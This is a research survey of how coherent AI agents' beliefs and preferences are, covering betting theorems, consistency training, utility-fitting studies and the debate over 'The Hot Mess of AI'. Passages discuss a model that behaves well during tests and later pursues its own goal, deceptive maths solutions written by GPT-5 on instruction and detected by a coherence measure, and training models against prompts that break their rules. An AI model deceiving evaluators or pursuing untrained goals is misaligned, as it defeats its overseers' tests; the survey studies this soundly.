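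An agent can bet perfectly and still have incoherent credences. If rain has a 70% chance, an agent with a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather will bet on rain and against dry weather. Both bets are optimal, so its regret is zero, even though its credences add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Nayebi proved that yes-or-no bets do not, in general, determine the underlying probabilities, because they depend only on whether each probability is above or below one half.

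A finer test is to have the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent above would choose a bet on dry weather over a 35% lottery, and so win 30% of the time instead of 35%. With ten lotteries, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an agent with no regret must have a credence between 65% and 75% for rain and between 25% and 35% for dry weather. Its credences could still add up to anything from 90% to 110%, and removing the remaining inconsistency would require more closely spaced lotteries.

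### Why one-step tasks require no world model

In this literature, a world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked when an agent needs one to succeed at tasks.

Suppose a robot has to open a door with its next action and can pull either of two levers. It only needs to know which lever is more likely to work, so it should pull the same one whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices on one-step goals put no limit on any of the probabilities.

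Longer tasks can require much more. Suppose the robot must pull one lever 100 times, and must commit at the start to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. If the lever works 70% of the time, a good agent will switch its answer when k is near 70. If the lever works 51% of the time, the switch comes near 51. Good performance for every k therefore requires a good estimate of the probability, and an observer can recover that estimate from the robot's choices. The recovered estimate of a probability P is off by at most

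√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of sub-goals in a task and δ is the agent's highest regret on any task. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the possible error is 0.68 with two sub-goals, which is useless, but 0.07 with 101. Rare events can still escape. If P is 0.001, the possible error with 101 sub-goals is almost 0.005, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

This theorem applies only to agents that have low regret on every task, see the full state of their environment, and make no random choices. Nayebi's theorem requires low regret only on average, and also covers random choices and hidden states. Cifuentes (2026) extended the result of Richens and colleagues in a similar direction in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, and showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

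None of these theorems limits what an agent wants, because every test supplies the goal. They show only that an agent's choices contain accurate information about its environment, which the agent might not use for other tasks.

### The reply from generalisation

Learned systems can generalise beyond their training. Someone who learns that the chances of rain and dry weather add up to 100% can apply the rule to elections, even if they have never lost a bet on an election. If a neural network learns such a rule because it helps on common tasks, using the same weights on other tasks could also remove inconsistencies that training never penalised. Richens and colleagues suggest that, to do a few simple tasks, an agent may have to learn enough about its environment to perform any task in principle.

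The reply works only if the general rule is easier to learn than a collection of narrow habits and applies correctly in the new cases. A rule can fail outside the conditions that shaped it, as animals' foraging rules can in a laboratory. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that scoring answers one at a time may produce consistency if the data have enough structure and cover enough cases, and the model is flexible enough. They doubt that coverage will improve much, because developers have already used most of the text they can easily obtain.

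In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, rewarding a model for accurate forecasts made it more consistent overall but less consistent on negation.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also found problems with negation when it checked whether models gave matching answers to logically equivalent questions. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that predates the GPT-6 series, was 86% consistent on basic propositional logic but only 50% consistent on nested negation. Explicit reasoning raised the overall consistency of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%. It did not help GPT-5.4 overall, because consistency improved on negation but fell severely on questions about "all" and "some".

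Making models larger does not reliably fix these inconsistencies either. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether the probabilities models assign to possible continuations are consistent with logical relations, and found that larger models sometimes did worse.

### Fine-tuning models to make coherent decisions

A more direct test is to train a model to be consistent in some situations and then measure its consistency in others. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), using six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

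Each problem was a choice between acting and holding back. In one, a student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. The model should offer support if its estimate of the dropout risk is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9.1%. The same formula applied to an animal deciding when to flee from a possible predator.

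The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. They combined each case with five pairs of costs and eight ways of presenting them, including as insurance, as a bet and as a choice between a certain payment and an uncertain one. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 problems.

They first asked for the probability five times without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence along with the costs and asked for a probability and a decision. This separates two kinds of incoherence. The stated probability may change even though only the costs were added, or the decision may contradict the probability given with it.

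When the models answered directly and had no special training, they contradicted their own stated probabilities in between a quarter and a half of their decisions. The larger models did hardly any better. Adding the costs also shifted the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples that paired its own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it. The examples did not include the actual outcomes, so the models could learn coherence from them but not accuracy. To measure transfer, the researchers kept five datasets out of training. They also left out two ways of presenting the costs at a time, which sometimes removed every example of a given payoff structure.

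Training the models to answer directly reduced both kinds of incoherence in every condition, but the gains transferred unevenly.

| New in the test | Decisions that contradicted the stated probability | Shift in probability when costs appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Within 3 percentage points of the rate for familiar subjects in five models, and lower in the sixth | Two to three times as large |
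| Payoff structure | 16% to 43%, above the rate for familiar presentations in every model | Larger by at most 2 percentage points |

So the models could apply the costs to new subjects, but they often failed when the costs appeared in an unfamiliar form. A model that had fully learned the general rule would apply it however the costs were presented.

Training on worked calculations gave the best results on problems presented in familiar ways, where three of the models made contradictory decisions less than 2% of the time. But on unfamiliar payoff structures, three models were less coherent than their untrained versions were when asked to reason step by step.

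In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length, so that no decision was justified. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of problems. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, yet the models that learned this skill still made contradictory decisions on 12% to 27% of problems with complete information. Here too, a process built from several parts was more coherent than a single model. When one model checked for missing costs and another made the decisions, the combined system was right on 88% to 99% of problems for five of the six models.

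These results only partly support the reply from generalisation. Training removed inconsistencies in subjects it hadn't covered, but it had penalised very similar ones. The reply must also hold where training penalised nothing similar, and transfer should be harder there. Larger models may generalise better, since three of the six were already fairly coherent when they reasoned step by step without this training.

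### Training on relations between answers

Developers can also reward consistency itself. Pres and colleagues contrast this with standard training, which scores each answer separately against an example or a grade. Consistency training scores a group of answers together. If y₁ and y₂ are a model's answers to related questions x₁ and x₂, a simple consistency score is

φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = 0 if the answers are consistent, and −1 if they are not.

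A developer adds this score, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary training objective. The new objective would penalize a model for being 70% confident that one town is larger than another and 60% confident that it is smaller, even if nobody knew which town was larger.

The ordinary objective is still necessary, because a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overcautious answers. The choice of relation also matters. Pres and colleagues want answers to stay the same when a user reveals an irrelevant opinion, but they cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users. They hope that training on many relations will teach a general habit of consistency, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow others. Transfer was uneven in the experiments by Yamin and colleagues, which is a reason for caution.

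Consistency training need not make a model less capable. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) used four methods to train five models to resist users' opinions and attempts to get around their safety rules. Average accuracy on three general benchmarks changed little, though the training was brief.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between answers as a substitute for an answer key. It defines coherence as how predictable a whole set of answers is to a pretrained model, rather than as consistency with the probability axioms. In its example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Mustard and ketchup are therefore the better answers when judged separately, but mayonnaise for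 both is more predictable when the answers are judged together.

The method starts with a model's answers to a set of questions. The model then answers one of the questions again, given the other questions and their answers, and this step repeats many times. In the main experiment, the model's weights did not change, and no one told it which answers were right. On sets of 100 school mathematics problems, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters improved from 24.9% to 35.6% correct after 40 rounds.

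The gain probably comes from using knowledge the model already had, since its developer had reported a score of 44.4% on the same benchmark with different prompts. Selecting for mutual agreement can favour answers that agree for the wrong reasons. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that fitted together well but was often wrong. The researchers reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original context. After many rounds, some of the text also became unnatural.

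Comparing answers can expose errors that scoring them separately misses. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deceptive solutions to mathematics problems. A much smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher scores when it judged them individually, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. GPT-5 was explicitly instructed to deceive, so the measure might not detect mistakes that arise naturally or deception that training has refined.

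### Exploiters who search for what training missed

An inconsistency that was rare in training can become common once someone profits from it, and low average regret gives little protection against this. Suppose an agent bets on events that have either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. If it always bets on the less likely outcome for the same 5.6% of events, and on the more likely outcome for the rest, its average regret is only 0.05. But an exploiter who offers only the bets it gets wrong will win 90% of the time.

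Limiting an agent's regret on every task in a set would rule out such a weakness within that set, but training may not achieve this. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, and even agents with low average regret failed completely at some goals.

Exploiting an inconsistency also creates the pressure to remove it that training lacked. If the inconsistency arose once in 10,000 training tasks but now arises in every trade, and developers train on the losses, that pressure grows 10,000-fold. People who made preference reversals mostly stopped after a few rounds of being exploited.

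Developers can train against inconsistencies before anyone exploits them. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a forecaster against an opponent that invents the consistency checks the forecaster is most likely to fail. Pres and colleagues describe a version in which a model learns to write prompts that make it break its own rules, and developers then train it to resist those prompts.

Whether this closes the gap depends on how far each repair generalises. Paleka and colleagues explain how a repair can fail even on the check it targets. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. If the repair averages each forecast with the next, the first two become about 0.55 and 0.65, which are still 0.1 apart. Such repairs also did not reliably carry over to other checks, so an exploiter could switch to a different kind of question.

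Developers also cannot train on losses they don't detect. A bad trade leaves a record in an account, but a user who rewords a request until the model agrees may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Exploiters will stop searching when the likely profit no longer covers the effort, so the inconsistencies that lose the least money may remain untested.

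## How consistent language models' preferences are

Researchers look for the inconsistencies that training has left in a language model's preferences by asking the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then check whether a single utility function could have produced the answers.

### Fitting a utility to pairwise choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they tested only about 9,000, picking the most informative as they went along. They collected 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

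They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each choice as if the language model drew a fresh utility for both outcomes and took the higher one. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The first should beat the second 84% of the time, the second should beat the third 84% of the time, and the first should beat the third 98% of the time. The fit therefore makes predictions about pairs it has not used, and the researchers tested it on choices they had held back.

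The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted the more common answer for 92.0% of the held-back pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Mazeika and colleagues found that accuracy rose with a model's score on the MMLU exam (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would form one 25% of the time. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes.

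"Utility Engineering" concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger, and reported that some of those values are alarming. Models that denied ranking people's lives when asked directly still made choices that implied they valued lives differently depending on the country.

### Varying an outcome by degree

A utility function that fits one list of choices may not fit new choices. For example, a model that would rather restore a wetland than build a museum should still choose the wetland if restoring it would also save a rare bird.

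Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with outcomes from the earlier list. They used a language model to write three less desirable and three more desirable variations of each outcome, and kept the 100 sets of seven versions that passed their checks. Models then chose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. As the versions become more desirable, a model should never choose them less often over a given alternative. On average across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5% of the pairings of a set with an alternative.

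When choosing between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. An outcome's place on its ladder also helped to predict held-out choices. The models therefore responded to improvements in general, but often made an error at some step of a ladder.

The table shows what share of sequences passed for each model tested both with and without reasoning. The first three rows are versions of one OpenAI model, from smallest to largest.

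| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models were not reliably more consistent, since the middle version of GPT-5.4 did better than the largest. Comparisons of size are also hard to interpret because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. Reasoning made all three versions of GPT-5.4 more consistent, and the smallest with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

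Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning, the models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species but only 39% of the time on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which are sharper on subjects such as freedom and religion.

One weakness of the test is that a sequence passes if the share of wins never changes. A model that rejects every version of an outcome therefore gets a perfect score, even if the improvements make no difference to its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its shares of wins also changed unusually little from step to step, so part of its apparent consistency may be insensitivity to the improvements.

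### Violations that noise cannot explain

Random noise around a single set of utilities can produce some contradictory preferences, so a few cycles would not refute the Thurstonian model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for contradictions too large for noise to explain.

Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then

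P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)].

For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the condition requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beat C only 75% of the time, the choices would violate the condition, even though A would still be the favourite and there would be no cycle. Choices satisfy the condition if they come from one set of utilities plus random noise drawn from the same distribution for every option.

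The researchers gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. In each task, the models compared two items and chose the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices were more inconsistent than noise around a single ranking could explain. When the researchers held the wording and order fixed, the inconsistencies were significant in every combination.

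In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter than the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which allows the utilities of some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A always has a utility of 2, B always has a utility of 1, and C has an average utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A beats B every time but beats C only 84% of the time, which violates the condition. Unequal noise could therefore explain some of the violations, but not a cycle like the one above. In the Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher average utility wins more than half the time, so the majority choices cannot form a cycle.

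Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and draws each answer from one of them. The combined answers can then form a cycle, as the combined choices of several consistent raters can. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. In the runaway car scenario, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human respondents.

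Having several rankings cannot fully explain the models' inconsistency. All 28 combinations of model and task had significant violations, including the 8 in which the analysis found effectively one ranking. Violations also occurred when models compared city populations, which have a correct order and involve no conflict of values. Some of what looks like a divided set of values may therefore be a more general inconsistency in how models compare things.

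### Prices and risky choices

Another way to test preferences is to ask for prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's tastes to six models and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $400 for another. If the flights cost $250 and $300, the first is worth $50 more than its price and the second $100 more. The person should then prefer the second flight until its price rises by $50. The researchers asked the model for that amount directly in a separate session and compared its answer with the amount implied by its earlier answers.

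The two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of them, the model clearly favoured different options under the two methods. No model's average answers fitted a single set of utilities. Even the best-fitting utilities were typically off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

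People make a similar mistake when they choose one of two lotteries but put a higher price on the other. Ford and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so their results do not show whether models are less consistent than people. They also tested models' judgements about someone else's preferences, which may be less consistent than models' choices between outcomes for themselves.

Language models were more consistent when choosing between risky investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. Each model had to answer with a single token, so it could not reason first. No model favoured a portfolio that was worse on both measures. Eleven models scored at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

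The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the strict version tested, adding a clearly inferior portfolio must not change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. The extra portfolio mostly changed the strength of a preference, not its direction, so it would reverse a choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

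Position also affected the models' choices. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one label. A reward based on investment returns would not penalise this bias when the portfolios are identical, because either choice earns the same return, but the bias could still affect close choices between different portfolios.

All twelve models were risk averse, but this may be because they had to answer immediately. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reasoned before answering usually chose the option with the higher expected value. For example, they would prefer a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, to a certain $5. Reasoning models also followed the four axioms of expected utility theory more closely.

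One apparent departure from expected utility maximisation remained even with reasoning. Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, usually preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. A maximiser would do this only if it thought the unknown chance was below 50%.

### How a good fit can hide conflicts

A single utility function can predict most of a model's choices even if the model often contradicts itself, because many comparisons are easy. For example, almost any sensible ranking puts curing a disease above receiving a coffee mug. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so a function that predicted the model's choice in 92% of them would still be wrong about nearly 10,000, and those errors could follow a pattern.

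The ladder test concentrates on harder comparisons, where each version is only slightly better than the last, and it requires six steps in a row without a fall. If each step independently had a 92% chance of passing, all six would pass only about 61% of the time (0.92⁶). Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows that a pass rate near 60% is compatible with a clear overall trend.

Averaging a model's answers can also hide conflicts between them. A model that always picks the first option looks indifferent once a researcher averages over both orders. If a model follows one ranking in 70% of its answers and a different one in the rest, its average choices may fit a single utility function well, even though a user who asks once gets an answer from only one of the rankings.

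The disagreement about size may have a similar explanation. Mazeika and colleagues compared models that ranged from very weak to among the strongest of their time, and the weakest often answered almost at random. Ajayi and colleagues used a stricter test on mostly newer models. More capable models may avoid the crudest inconsistencies without reliably avoiding subtler ones.

### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

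A model may not act on the preferences it states, even if its answers are perfectly consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and found that larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility, but these answers were still stated choices rather than actions.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: political policies, and saving lives of different nationalities, of different religions and of different animal species. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

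Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese text into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in another. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcome.

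The researchers also compared prompts that differed in other ways. The table gives the results for the 28 combinations of model and task, leaving out ties.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
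| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could produce better work, and the judges could recognise it, but a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. The 95% confidence interval for this last result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is probably small.

Entries did worse when a win would fund something generally harmful, beating those from a competition with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this result may reflect safety training rather than the models' own rankings. They also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

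This pattern makes sense if training rewards good work regardless of what the work will fund. A model that wrote worse essays for causes it ranked low would get less reward, so selection would favour models whose effort doesn't depend on their preferences. The experiment does not rule out that preferences influence other decisions, such as which of two causes an AI agent would support with real money.

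*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of economic games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself. Errors about a partner's earnings and the environment varied by game and model.

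### Which stage of training is responsible

Pretraining, later training and reasoning before answering could each make preferences more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues think the values themselves probably come from pretraining, because models from different developers have more similar utilities as they get larger, and they learn from much of the same text. But developers also use similar methods in later training, and two models can have similar values without either having very consistent preferences.

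The ladder test offers the closest comparison between training stages. GLM-4.5's base version, which had only been through pretraining, passed on 10.1% of sequences, and the fully trained version passed on 79.5% without reasoning. This gap is weaker evidence that later training creates consistency than it appears, because the researchers measured the two versions differently. For the base model, they used the probabilities of its possible answers, which can register a very slight fall between steps. For the other models, including the fully trained version, they used actual answers, generated at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so many steps probably ended in ties, which count as passes.

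A less strict measure showed almost no difference between the base model (0.964) and the fully trained version (0.957). It measures how closely a sequence follows a curve that only rises or only falls, with 1 for a perfect match. Pretraining may therefore have produced most of the overall trend, and some of the apparent gain from later training may have come from the stricter scoring.

Later training can change preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices on new portfolios closely matched the target. The model also treated identical portfolios more evenly, and its score on this measure rose from 0.84 to about 0.99. This shows what training can do when it targets a specific utility function, but ordinary later training has no such target.

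*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared hundreds of versions of a model after different sequences of training on political preferences. The training stages were imitation of example answers, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Versions whose last stage used very different mixtures of examples could end up with the same political leaning, so the last stage did not simply overwrite the earlier ones. The comparison covers which political side a model favours, but not whether its preferences are consistent with one another.

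In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe two imaginary places with meaningless names. While a model processed the passages about one place, they added a pattern of internal activity associated with pleasant or unpleasant text. They then removed the pattern and asked the model which place it would choose. In five of seven models, the pattern clearly affected the choice, even when the visible text was identical.

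The researchers repeated the test on four versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training. The effect was nearly absent after pretraining, small after training on example answers, and close to full strength after direct preference optimisation. It weakened slightly after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The pattern hardly changed after pretraining, so preference training seems to have connected an existing pattern to the model's choices. But a model could respond to such patterns and still choose in cycles, so Berg and Kaiser's result does not show where coherent preferences come from.

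None of these studies isolates that source. A direct test would measure fit, cycles and violations of strong stochastic transitivity at each stage of one model's training, using the same scoring. The four OLMo versions are publicly available, so researchers could run this test without training a new model.

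## Whether the errors of more capable models are more consistent

Preference tests look for contradictions between a model's answers to different questions. A model may also answer the same question differently on different attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error comes from this variation. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail in the same way each time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal should, or unpredictably, like a "hot mess".

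### Bias, variance and their ratio

The method splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

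In the simplest case, a model's code either passes or fails a software test. If it passes in a fraction p of attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). For a set of tests, the ratio is the total variance divided by the total error. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tests many times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it always passes | 60 | 90 |
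| Tests it passes half the time | 10 | 8 |
| Tests it always fails | 30 | 2 |
| Average error | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Average squared bias | 0.325 | 0.04 |
| Average variance | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| Error-incoherence | 7% | 33% |

Model B fails far less often, and its results vary on fewer tests. But its error-incoherence is almost five times as high. It has almost no consistent failures, so variation accounts for a larger share of its errors.

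When training minimises squared error, reducing the squared bias by 0.01 lowers the loss exactly as much as reducing the variance by 0.01. Error-incoherence therefore indicates which of the two has been harder to remove.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and the general knowledge exam MMLU. The models also tried to fix 500 real software problems from SWE-bench and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

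Each model attempted every question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers asked each question three times with each of ten sets of example questions. The measured variation therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in the output. They let the Anthropic and OpenAI models give a probability for every option, so a model could express doubt without switching answers.

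The researchers then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions it took. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. For Qwen3, this relationship was nearly the same at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to one question about disconnection on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

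Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. One critic called the result trivial because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason for consistent misalignment to increase as well. But bias in these tests includes ordinary ignorance as well as misalignment, such as always choosing the same wrong answer to a chemistry question. Both bias and variance were higher on questions that took longer, but variance rose faster than bias, which does not follow from difficulty alone.

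To separate reasoning length from question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Another critic replied that the questions themselves could still explain this. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one of four options, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. A model might also reason for longer because it is already wavering between answers. The comparison shows that longer reasoning and more varied errors occur together, but not that one causes the other.

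Instructing models to reason for longer, by contrast, made them more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger reasoning budget gives a model more opportunity to correct its mistakes.

Averaging several attempts reduces variation more reliably. In a test with o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If single answers had a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, their error-incoherence would be 75%. Averaging ten answers would cut the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to 23%. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually cannot go back and average several attempts.

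### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models got larger, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence therefore fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest.

The rise in error-incoherence with model size on hard questions is weak. The researchers describe it as noisy, and on MMLU it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models but not in Meta's Llama 3. A critic pointed out that even for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

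Small networks trained to imitate an optimiser showed a clearer trend. The optimiser searched for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by repeatedly taking a step of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction. The networks, which had 47,000 to 5 million parameters, learned to predict each step as a string of digits. Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

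Critics objected that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. Bias in this experiment is therefore a poor model of a capable system with the wrong goal. The networks also always chose the most probable next token, so the variance reflects differences between starting points rather than between repeated attempts at the same problem.

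The paper also includes a survey that one of its researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher in intelligence tended to rank lower in coherence. However, the coherence question covered both whether an entity pursues a single fixed goal and whether it avoids undermining itself. A hospital that treats patients, trains doctors and does research has several goals, but it does not necessarily undermine any of them.

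### The dispute over what the ratio means

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The main objection was that a ratio cannot support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, but it almost never fails and could be a highly competent agent. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of zero, though it pursues no goal.

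Varied behaviour can also be useful, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to choose at random. Training with Yu and colleagues' calibration reward, which favours varied wrong answers, could make a model more useful while raising its error-incoherence.

A low ratio also doesn't mean that a model's beliefs are consistent with each other. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions, GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts hardly changed, but they still allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Error-incoherence compares a model's attempts at the same question, so it cannot detect a contradiction between answers to different questions if the model gives those same answers every time.

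Sohl-Dickstein replied that a high ratio would be reassuring even in a powerful model. If such a model pursued a goal it had not been trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. AI companies work hard to reduce total error, but this does not strongly favour any particular split between bias and variance. Sohl-Dickstein also expects trends measured in small systems to predict the behaviour of very capable ones better than thought experiments do.

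Critics also asked about a deceptive model that behaves well during tests and pursues its own goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which counts as bias. That is correct, but a researcher would observe the bias only in a test where the model acted on its goal. The few errors it made in the tests it passed could be entirely random.

The results are even weaker evidence about badly chosen rewards. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks because the right answers were clear. A more capable model will pursue a wrong objective more reliably. The researchers expect the second part to dominate as other sources of error shrink, so they recommend more work on specifying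 goals correctly.

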